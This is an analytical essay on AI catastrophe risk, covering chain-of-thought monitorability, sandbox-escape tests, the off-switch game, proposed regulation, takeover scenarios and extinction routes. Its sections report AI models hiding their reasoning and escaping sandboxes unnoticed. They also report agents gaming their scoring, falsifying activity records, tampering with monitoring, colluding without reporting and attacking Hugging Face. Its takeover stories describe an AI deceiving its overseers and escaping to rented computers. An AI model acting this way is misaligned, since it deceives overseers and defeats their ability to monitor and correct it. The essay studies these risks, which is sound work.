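After releasing a model, developers monitor what it does, often using another AI because agents produce far more text than people can read. The monitor typically reviews both the agent's actions and its written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence.

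Models write a *chain of thought* because they solve hard problems better when they write out the steps. An AI that has to write down a plan in order to follow it can't easily hide the plan from someone who reads the text. Monitoring the chain of thought fails as a safeguard if the AI can plan without writing or can control what it writes.

AISI found that recent models are getting better at both. It tested the first ability with maths problems that models had to answer without writing any working. The hardest problems that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports, while those that the models AISI tested earlier solved would take at most 6. To test the second ability, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over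 tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI asked models to try to leave a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an AI can reach. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its protections off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

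Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI has reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents write down much less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored. Some of its agents tried to alter the records of their own activity or to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. Their written reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with it.

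Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Planning a takeover would take a lot of reasoning, so monitoring should remain effective for that task longer than for most others. Even so, the increase from 6 minutes to 40 is large. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor, in which case people will have to accept more of that safety without being able to check it.

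Researchers could do without the written reasoning if they could read a model's internal activity directly, which is the aim of *interpretability* research. Anthropic's team once hoped to explain completely how a network works, but Lindsey announced in December 2026 that it now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had given up on full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Interpretability tools would be the best way to expose a treacherous turn, because they don't depend on what the AI chooses to show. Some of the Anthropic team's tools translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are not ready to replace the written reasoning, which is becoming less informative.

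Using one AI to monitor another works only if the monitor reports what it sees. Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that it would, because he thinks current misalignment is bounded, meaning that a model's failures relate to the task people gave it. An agent assigned to write software may cheat at that task, and a monitor assigned to look for cheating may be careless, but they have no common aim that would lead them to collude. People can therefore use a monitor that is stronger than the agent, for instance by giving it more time to think, and they can add more monitors. If each of five monitors independently catches half of all bad actions, together they miss about 3%. Adding monitors doesn't help if all of them secretly share the agent's goal, because then none of them would report its bad actions.

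### Switching it off

If a test or a monitor shows that something is wrong, someone has to be able to stop the AI. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an AI would still prefer to let humans switch it off.

In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, shut itself down, or propose it to a human, who will either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but only the human is sure what that is.

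Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The three choices are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Shutting down: 0
- Letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The human allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it is bad, so the robot gets the gain without the loss. This holds for any numbers. If U is the action's unknown worth to the human, letting the human decide is worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be lower than either the average of U or 0. The robot needs no rule against disabling the switch, because the human's decision shows it whether the action is good.

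The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on its sharing the human's aims. Without either one, the advantage of deferring disappears:

| The AI | Acting at once | Shutting down | Letting the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the human's aims but is unsure about the action | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Shares the human's aims and is certain the action is worth +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Values the action at 10 for reasons of its own | 10 | 0 | 6 |

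An AI that is certain gains nothing by asking, and even the slightest chance that the human will refuse by mistake makes acting the better choice. An AI with its own reasons to act, such as the paperclips it would get, loses by asking because the human will refuse four times in ten. The scenario is about this second kind of AI, so the game doesn't show that a switch would stop it, only what developers would have to build instead.

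Making an AI unsure about what people want may not be enough to make it defer to them, because people make mistakes. Suppose an AI that shares our aims thinks an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20, while not acting is worth 0. Acting is worth 8.5 on average, and asking a human who never errs is worth 9.5. If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, asking is worth only 8.45, so the AI does slightly better by ignoring the human. A superintelligence would probably know more and make fewer mistakes than its overseers, so its reason to defer would shrink as it became more capable. This does no harm if the AI is right about what people want, but if it is confidently wrong, it will override the off switch in the situation the switch was meant for.

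The game also assumes a single, working switch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that a misaligned superintelligence could escape its developers' computers and spread across the internet, after which nobody could unplug it. Adler notes that even Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, expects an AI to escape this way at some point and cause a lot of damage. Lee doubts that it could cause extinction.

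A treacherous turn would make the off switch useless even if the AI never escaped, because people have no reason to turn off an AI that has done nothing wrong, especially one that earns its owner billions.

### What law could do

Competing companies control the tests, monitors and switches. Governments can require every company to use these safeguards, or ban companies from building a superintelligence.

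Aaronson and Barak argued in 2023 that in Paperclipalypse, only the most draconian rules might matter. If almost anyone with a few billion dollars could build a self-improving AI without the exotic materials that nuclear weapons require, ordinary regulation would delay extinction by a few years at most. The only way they could imagine preventing it was a worldwide ban backed by military force. They concluded that, however likely Paperclipalypse is, it may make sense to concentrate on the other four scenarios they describe, where more moderate measures can help, but this holds only if a worldwide ban is hopeless.

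Yudkowsky and Soares think the catastrophe is avoidable. Their book calls for an international treaty to restrict research into superintelligence, and they have published a draft. As Adler summarises the plan, governments would monitor the most powerful AI chips and limit the publication of research that makes AI software more efficient. MIRI also thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

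Limiting chips is a partial answer to Aaronson and Barak, since few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large stock of them is hard to hide. But the limit weakens as software improves. If software keeps doubling in efficiency every nine months, the same chips will do about a hundred times as much work after five years. The treaty therefore has to cover research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to police.

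Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to last until people know how to direct a superintelligence's goals, and then want humanity to build one. They do not ask any company to stop alone. They accept that an executive may sincerely consider their own project the least bad of many, but think the executive should say openly that it would be better to shut down every project, including their own. Adler used to make a similar point to executives at OpenAI. When he reviewed the book, he knew of no company that had said this in public.

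By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several companies had moved partway towards supporting a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei still considers the 2023 call for a pause premature because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act as coherent agents. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to improve AI across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

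In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside the companies, and it would let governments block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but this wait would keep generations of AI at least two or three months apart, however quickly the research went. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a weakness the evaluators would address.

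Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, The Next Web reported. They want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using *perplexity* as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could increase the risk, since a faulty reward can give an AI the wrong goals.

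Both proposals rely heavily on testing. An AI that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested would pass the assessments Amodei wants. It would also help its developer show that its safeguards were adequate, as Altman and Brockman want. A halt doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't require anyone to tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one.

Strict rules could also leave very few people in control of the most powerful AI. Barak thinks a future under a small group of unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off. He is wary of measures that reduce competition between developers or reserve advanced AI for a chosen few, and he wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. That approach is poorly suited to a treacherous turn, because no measurement would detect a successful one until it was too late.

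David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large developer can more easily pay for outside evaluators and wait three months than a new competitor can. This is a reason to look closely at the details of any law the industry proposes, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The charge is also a weak objection to the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would stop the companies' most ambitious work.

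The Trump administration has promised to remove unnecessary regulation in order to win an AI race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that the United States might lose, that the race might cause a war, and that both countries might lose control of what they build. Each side would be tempted to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who wrote the paper, don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an agreement could still be possible. If they are wrong, a halt that only one side observed might only change which country builds superintelligence.

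### Why the safeguards could fail together

No single safeguard has to be perfect if there are several. Suppose that tests, monitoring, the off switch and the law each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all four will fail one time in 10,000 (0.1⁴).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all four at once. That cause occurs once in 100 times, so all four now fail together at about that rate, a hundred times as often as before. If half of the failures have a shared cause, all four fail together about once in 20 times. A fifth or sixth safeguard then adds very little protection unless it is immune to the same cause.

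In the scenario, the AI itself is the shared cause of the safeguards' failures. If it hides its goals well enough to pass the tests, the monitors have little to report, the developers have no reason to use the off switch, and legislators see no need to act. A superintelligence could also look for weak points in the safeguards, which doesn't happen in an ordinary accident.

Human weakness can also cause several safeguards to fail together. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, point out that every safeguard depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the rules, the people who write the code and the devices that cut the power. A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, overlook alarms and lobby against regulation. So the most valuable additions are safeguards that would work even if the AI could perfectly fake good behavior. A limit on chips is one, and reading the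 AI's internal activity may become another.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that imperfect safeguards could make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If someone gives it to her, she may fall far enough to die instead of breaking a few bones. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail at some point, safeguards that postpone the first failure mean it will happen when AI is more powerful.

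A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Suppose AI without safeguards would soon kill 10,000, while a failure of superintelligence would kill 8 billion. Safeguards that postpone the danger until superintelligence arrives would then reduce expected deaths only if they also kept the chance of failure at that point below one in 800,000.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is wrong. The weakest premise is that a serious failure is certain whatever people do. People can use the time they gain to develop better methods, and they can learn from failures that kill nobody. The argument is more convincing against measures that remove the symptoms of misalignment and leave the cause in place. For example, a developer who trains a model until it stops saying alarming things in tests may only be delaying a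 failure and making it worse when it comes.

### One try, or many warnings

Engineers normally make things reliable by letting them fail and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence. They describe a gap between the time before an AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", they write in a passage that Adler quotes, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

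They compare this to space probes. Nobody can fully reproduce a Mars landing on Earth, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its designers failed to anticipate. The lander cost more than $100 million, but engineers could build another. Other dangerous technologies also rest on better theory than AI does. Nuclear engineers know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it could take over.

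Someone might try to create a second chance, for example by detecting bad goals early and turning the AI off before it could escape. Adler replies that this scheme would then have to work the first time. Even so, two schemes that might each fail are safer than one, unless they fail for the same reason. Adler also suspects that such schemes would add some robustness, but wouldn't want to bet on them when the stakes are so high.

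Barak doubts that AI will go from safe to dangerous in a single leap. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI called Sable that develops a desire to escape and take over. Barak finds their story much less realistic than *AI 2027*, where each generation of AI helps to build and align the next, and each may be less trustworthy than the last. On that path, the last safe AIs would be almost as capable as the first dangerous one, and developers could try out their methods on the safe ones. Barak thinks warning signs should appear along the way. He wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch scheming when it first appears and the model is still bad at it.

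The events of 2026 partly support him. In the usual version of the scenario, no smaller incident warns people first, but AI models attacked real computer systems while they were still far too weak to threaten humanity. In response, AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests, Anthropic changed how it contains and monitors its models, and Amodei called for a slower pace.

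But these warnings were about AIs that go too far in pursuit of a task, while the scenario is about AIs that hide a goal of their own. Preventing the first doesn't guarantee that anyone would notice the second. People may also get used to incidents that do limited damage, especially if each new model is more useful than the last.

Even on Barak's gradual path, some AI would be the first that could take over if it tried. Its developers would know a great deal about its predecessors, but none of them would have had a real chance to take over. How much this matters depends on whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity, which is an assumption of the one-try argument.

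## Whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity

A superintelligence would start as a program that can only send and receive data. To take over the world, it would need influence outside its developer's computers, people or robots to do physical work, and a lead that neither humans nor other AIs could close.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes one way to gain that influence in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An AI could arrange to run on a cloud company's machines, either paying the bill itself or running without the payer's knowledge, so nobody could unplug it. It could then spread by hacking more computers or getting money.

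The need for physical work is a tighter limit. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people supply all of them. An AI that killed those people before robots could do their jobs would soon shut down, so until then it would have to keep them alive and working, and probably unaware of its plans.

### A lead that nobody can close

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other areas big enough to allow complete world domination. The strongest power can still lack one. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't rule the world or stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

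*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how a small lead in AI could grow into a military advantage over rivals. Once AI does most AI research, the leader's lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to invent weapons and run the factories that make them, until it can disable its rivals' defences cheaply and at little risk to itself. Some people who expect this think a lead of a few months could be enough. They usually picture a country as the winner and assume it can control its AI. If it can't, the AI would have the advantage instead.

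The argument is weakest at the step from better AI to better weapons. Factories take time to build, and a rival that saw them going up would have good reason to attack them, or the leader's data centres, before it was too late. An AI already working for its country's armed forces would arouse less suspicion, at least at home.

### Two takeover stories

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of their book on the story of Sable, which they offer as an example, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander retells it in *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten.

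The company DeepAI builds Sable, an AI that becomes much smarter the more chips it runs on, and uses all its chips at once to run Sable on hard maths problems. DeepAI forbids Sable to improve itself and has a smaller AI watch it, but Sable gradually starts thinking in a way that the smaller AI doesn't understand. Sable ensures that its goal of escaping carries over to the weaker version that DeepAI sells to the public. Copies of that version find one another, and some escape to rented computers. They collect money and human helpers, including people who think of Sable as their boyfriend.

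Sable still needs people to keep its data centres running, so it starts a pandemic rather than killing everyone. Humanity, desperate for cures and short of workers, gives Sable more computing power and lets AIs run much of the economy. Until then Sable has put off making itself superintelligent because it isn't sure that a smarter version would keep its goals. The extra computing power lets it solve that problem and become superintelligent. Once robots or nanotechnology can keep its data centres running, it no longer needs humans.

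The story requires one AI to advance suddenly while the rest of the world does not adapt. Kraus points out that DeepAI does no real safety testing, that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and that nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Alexander mainly objects to the technique that suddenly makes Sable smarter. He calls it an unjustified extra assumption that happens to produce what Yudkowsky and Soares already expected, a single AI that turns from safe to dangerous at a specific moment.

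Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped write the best-known alternative. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By mid-2027 its AIs have made research ten times as fast. They produce Agent-4, a misaligned, superhuman AI researcher that tries to pass its own goals to its successor instead of the ones OpenBrain wants.

The story then has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the people overseeing OpenBrain vote to slow down, discover what Agent-4 is doing, shut it down and build models that are easier to understand. In the "race" ending, work continues because of fear of China. AIs gradually take over weapons development and the economy. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace agreement between their countries but is a bargain between themselves. Robots spread until people are no longer needed,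 and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

This version requires misalignment to survive several generations of testing, officials to carry on despite warning signs, and leaders to trust AIs with factories and weapons, but it doesn't require a sudden leap. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak calls it much more realistic than Sable's story, both for that reason and because the AIs develop inside believable companies and national-security institutions. He can't rule it out, but research from the last few years makes him think it less likely.

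The stories also differ in how much power the AI has to take for itself. Sable steals, hides and manipulates, while Agent-4's successor mostly accepts what people give it. Alexander recalls that around 2005, sceptics insisted nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. He now expects investors to compete to build automated factories for it. So a takeover may not require brilliant hacking, and people could do a lot to prevent one by keeping control of weapons and industry.

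### Is intelligence enough?

Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". Each obstacle Sable overcomes is also a chance to stop it. If AI companies and biological laboratories tightened their security, Sable might fail to steal a copy of itself or to start its pandemic. Cheap AIs could also check a more powerful AI's memories, emails and posts for signs of malice.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general objection with a parable. Several gods have each created a species, and the god of the apes predicts that humans will win because of their brains. The redwood god replies that no creature can think its way into orbit, and that it would first have to evolve a metabolism that refines rocket fuel. Humans reached the moon with ordinary metabolisms, because intelligence let them build everything else they needed.

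The parable shows what intelligence can do for a species, but it leaves out how much time and how many people this took. The cleverest person alive 50,000 years ago couldn't have built a rocket. A superintelligence could make up for some of the missing time and people, since it could copy itself within minutes and might think thousands of times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But the modern army wins with weapons that took two centuries of research and industry to develop, and sceptics doubt that an AI could get that far ahead quickly.

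Speed of thought helps less when a project also involves physical work. Suppose human engineers would need ten years to develop a new weapon, five for thinking and five for experiments and construction. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in two days but still needs five years for the rest. To finish in six months, it would have to cut the physical work by about 90 percent.

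Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could overpower humanity. In their view, it would replace many experiments with computer simulations and learn far more than humans do from existing data. It would also design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time, but doubts that they would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

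Our failure to find a winning plan for a superintelligence is weak evidence that none exists. Barak notes that in standard game theory, both players know every available move. A much more intelligent player could predict the other's strategy and have moves the other has never thought of. Slow manufacturing protects people only if they notice the danger and use the time to respond. In the "race" ending, the AIs take about three years, and they spend most of that time doing work that people want done.

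### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts software and AI models.

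Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by accident, so they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. One agent sent others hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also worked out how to falsify records of what they had done, in order to fool a check on their methods that OpenAI had apparently never put in place. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

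Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the AI agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most kept going. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

Defense One (2026) reported that Cotra, who co-led the investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators described it as a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

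Three people spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the break-in went (Greenblatt, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also reports that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release carried out most of the attack, and it was running with reduced safeguards so that the test would show its full abilities.

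These agents were trying to get a better score, not to take over anything, and their activity dropped sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. But they organised themselves in large numbers without instructions, divided up the work and broke into an outside company. An AI attempting a takeover would need all those abilities.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports Amodei's September warning that an AI swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six months to a year. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei thought this one could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

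In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) asked security specialists about the warning, and several rejected it. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers such a takeover nearly impossible because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas a swarm of AIs needs a model and a lot of computing power. The owner of a commercial model can cut off the swarm's access, and attackers who use a free model still have to pay for the computing. Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea "far-fetched" and complains that people who tell such stories don't explain how it would happen.

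Other specialists Sabin interviewed were more worried. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said agents could cause damage worldwide by breaking into just a few widely used software suppliers. Something similar happened by accident in 2024, when a faulty update from a single security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

The sceptics are probably right that "the entire internet" is an exaggeration. Even a successful botnet of this kind would fall well short of ruling the world, because it would not command armies or grow food. Lee's point about computing power is also good, although an AI that stole its computing power, as Aguirre imagines, would escape that limit until somebody noticed.

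Another criticism is that the incident shows poor security rather than rogue AI. Guerrero-Saade calls it negligence. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what their training had rewarded, inside a system that no security engineer would have allowed to run. This may well explain the incident, but it is not very reassuring, because both takeover stories depend on careless people, and here a leading AI company was careless with a powerful model.

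### One AI or many

People might have help against a misaligned superintelligence. Kraus suggests that by the time one exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, many of which might want to prevent any single agent from taking over. The leading companies are also close together in AI development. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises *AI 2027* so that OpenBrain has two competitors only one month behind, which seemed to match the industry better at the start of 2026.

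Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing flaws and monitoring networks around the clock easier. He is less sure about biological weapons. He argues that if intelligence grows with computing power, defenders with more computing power than attackers could gain an advantage in many other areas. His argument is about human attackers. Against a misaligned AI, the same advantage helps only if the defenders' own AIs are trustworthy.

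Yudkowsky and Soares think that if nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, none of the AIs will be reliably on our side, and they could coordinate among themselves and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

If all the powerful AIs are misaligned, the outcome depends heavily on whether they fight or make a deal. Suppose two equally strong AIs with different goals both want the world's resources, which are worth 100 points to each, and a war would destroy 40 points' worth. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so fighting is worth 30 points on average, while an even, peaceful split is worth 50. Both do better with a deal, like the one the American and Chinese AIs make in the "race" ending of AI 2027. They have no reason to include humans in the deal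 unless humans can help or hurt them.

But a deal between AIs is hard to keep if each fears that the other will grow faster and break it later. Humans also have something to offer while they still control the chips and the power supply. An AI could expose its rival's plot to them and ask in return for more than half of the resources, or just for its own survival. Humans would lose that leverage once the AIs no longer needed them. If the AIs went to war instead, they might destroy much of what humans need to live, and the human survivors would have to deal with the winner.

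The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that AIs will cooperate with each other, since about 1,200 agents joined in and none reported the others. But most of those involved in the attack were copies of one model, and all were trying to beat the same scoring system. AIs from rival companies, or an AI assigned to catch cheating, might behave differently. The incident is therefore compatible with Barak's view that AIs with unrelated tasks have no common aim to collude over.

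### Killing every last person

An AI could defeat humanity without killing everyone. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction, which would be harder. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

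| Route | RAND's judgement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not an extinction threat | People are too numerous and too spread out for even the world's 12,000 or more warheads to kill them all |
| Engineered pandemic | A plausible extinction threat | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
| Climate change | Not a threat from ordinary warming, but possible with much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to produce enormous amounts of them without anyone stopping it |

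The last survivors would be the hardest to kill. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get below that number, an AI would have to leave fewer than one person in a million alive.

RAND also judged that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. ABC News notes that this could change if countries involved AI in their decisions about nuclear weapons, or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

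On any of the three routes, the team concluded, an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans, since it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed

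Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all of these, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watch more closely for new diseases.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an AI much smarter than RAND's researchers would keep to these three routes. It also argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The group argued that an AI already in control could cause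 extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The Rotterdam example omits that the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already inside the country and could occupy it. An AI would need an equivalent, such as robots, drones or human soldiers who took its orders. But the Observatory is right that control is easier to achieve than extinction, and this makes RAND's list less reassuring. An AI that already ruled the world would have the physical systems and no longer need to hide. It could wait until robots had made people unnecessary. It might not even need extinction as an objective, if its use of the planet left people unable to live there.

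## How extinction could follow as a side effect

Suppose an AI controls the world's factories, power plants and weapons, has robots to do its physical work, and doesn't care what happens to people. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that this AI wouldn't have to set out to kill people, because the things it did for other reasons would be enough to kill them.

### Soares's argument from indifference

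Soares begins with an AI's use of matter and energy. Living things store energy, and an AI could burn them to slightly speed up whatever else it was doing. He recalls that burning the living things in a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there, though he hasn't checked the figure for years.

Even if he is right, fuel is a poor reason to expect extinction. A solar panel that converts a fifth of the light would collect as much energy in fifty days and keep working for decades. All human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than the coal the world burns in a month. Yudkowsky's line about people being made of useful atoms is therefore a little misleading. An AI would gain far more from the land, water and sunlight that people depend on than from their bodies.

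An AI might cause human extinction even if it touched nothing on Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth. To collect more of that energy, an AI might surround the Sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output. Soares says the Earth would then freeze.

Freezing is less certain than he suggests, because machines turn the energy they use into heat. If a shell inside the Earth's orbit used all the sunlight on the spot, it would have to give off about the same amount of power in infrared radiation. The Earth might stay fairly warm, but it would be dark, and plants can't live on infrared. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that life on Earth could persist only if a sphere of solar panels extended beyond the Earth's orbit, and that such a sphere would warm the planet. A partial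 sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as we are could capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees, but building it would take almost twice the mass of the Moon in silicon. So an AI could collect an enormous amount of sunlight without killing us, but an indifferent AI would choose that design only if it happened to be the most convenient.

A Dyson sphere would also come late, after the AI had built a lot of industry closer to Earth. Christiano commented under the essay that rapid industrialisation wrecking the Earth's climate is a much more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

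Soares argues that an indifferent AI would exploit the Earth as well as the asteroids, because it would use any place that yields more than it takes to exploit. People often object that the Earth holds only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so an AI would mine the asteroids instead. But if the asteroids yield a net 1,000 units of energy and the Earth yields a net 1, an AI seeking energy will take all 1,001.

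This reasoning also appears outside MIRI. Amadori and colleagues quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought it more likely that an AI would be largely indifferent to us and wipe us out in pursuit of some other goal. Soares stresses that his essay is only about an AI that doesn't care about us at all. Whether a real AI might care a little, and how little it would have to care, is a separate argument.

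### Three causes of death

Discussions of this subject often run together three reasons why people might die after a takeover:

| Cause | Why people die | The AI's attitude to people |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Its industry destroys what they need to live | Indifferent |
| Precaution | They might build a rival AI or interfere in some other way | Indifferent |
| Hostility | It wants them gone for its own sake | Opposed |

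An AI that killed people as a precaution would stop if they could no longer threaten it, while a hostile AI would carry on. The two are easy to confuse because both kill on purpose. In the popular version of Paperclipalypse, the AI has nothing against people as such, but it is ruthless and works out that killing everyone serves its goal best.

Soares usually has the by-product case in mind. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he said that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could happen without a plot or sudden seizure of power. In its scenario, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and become the main customers of the world's businesses.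 Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. People protest, but they don't have enough money or votes to matter. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side effects.

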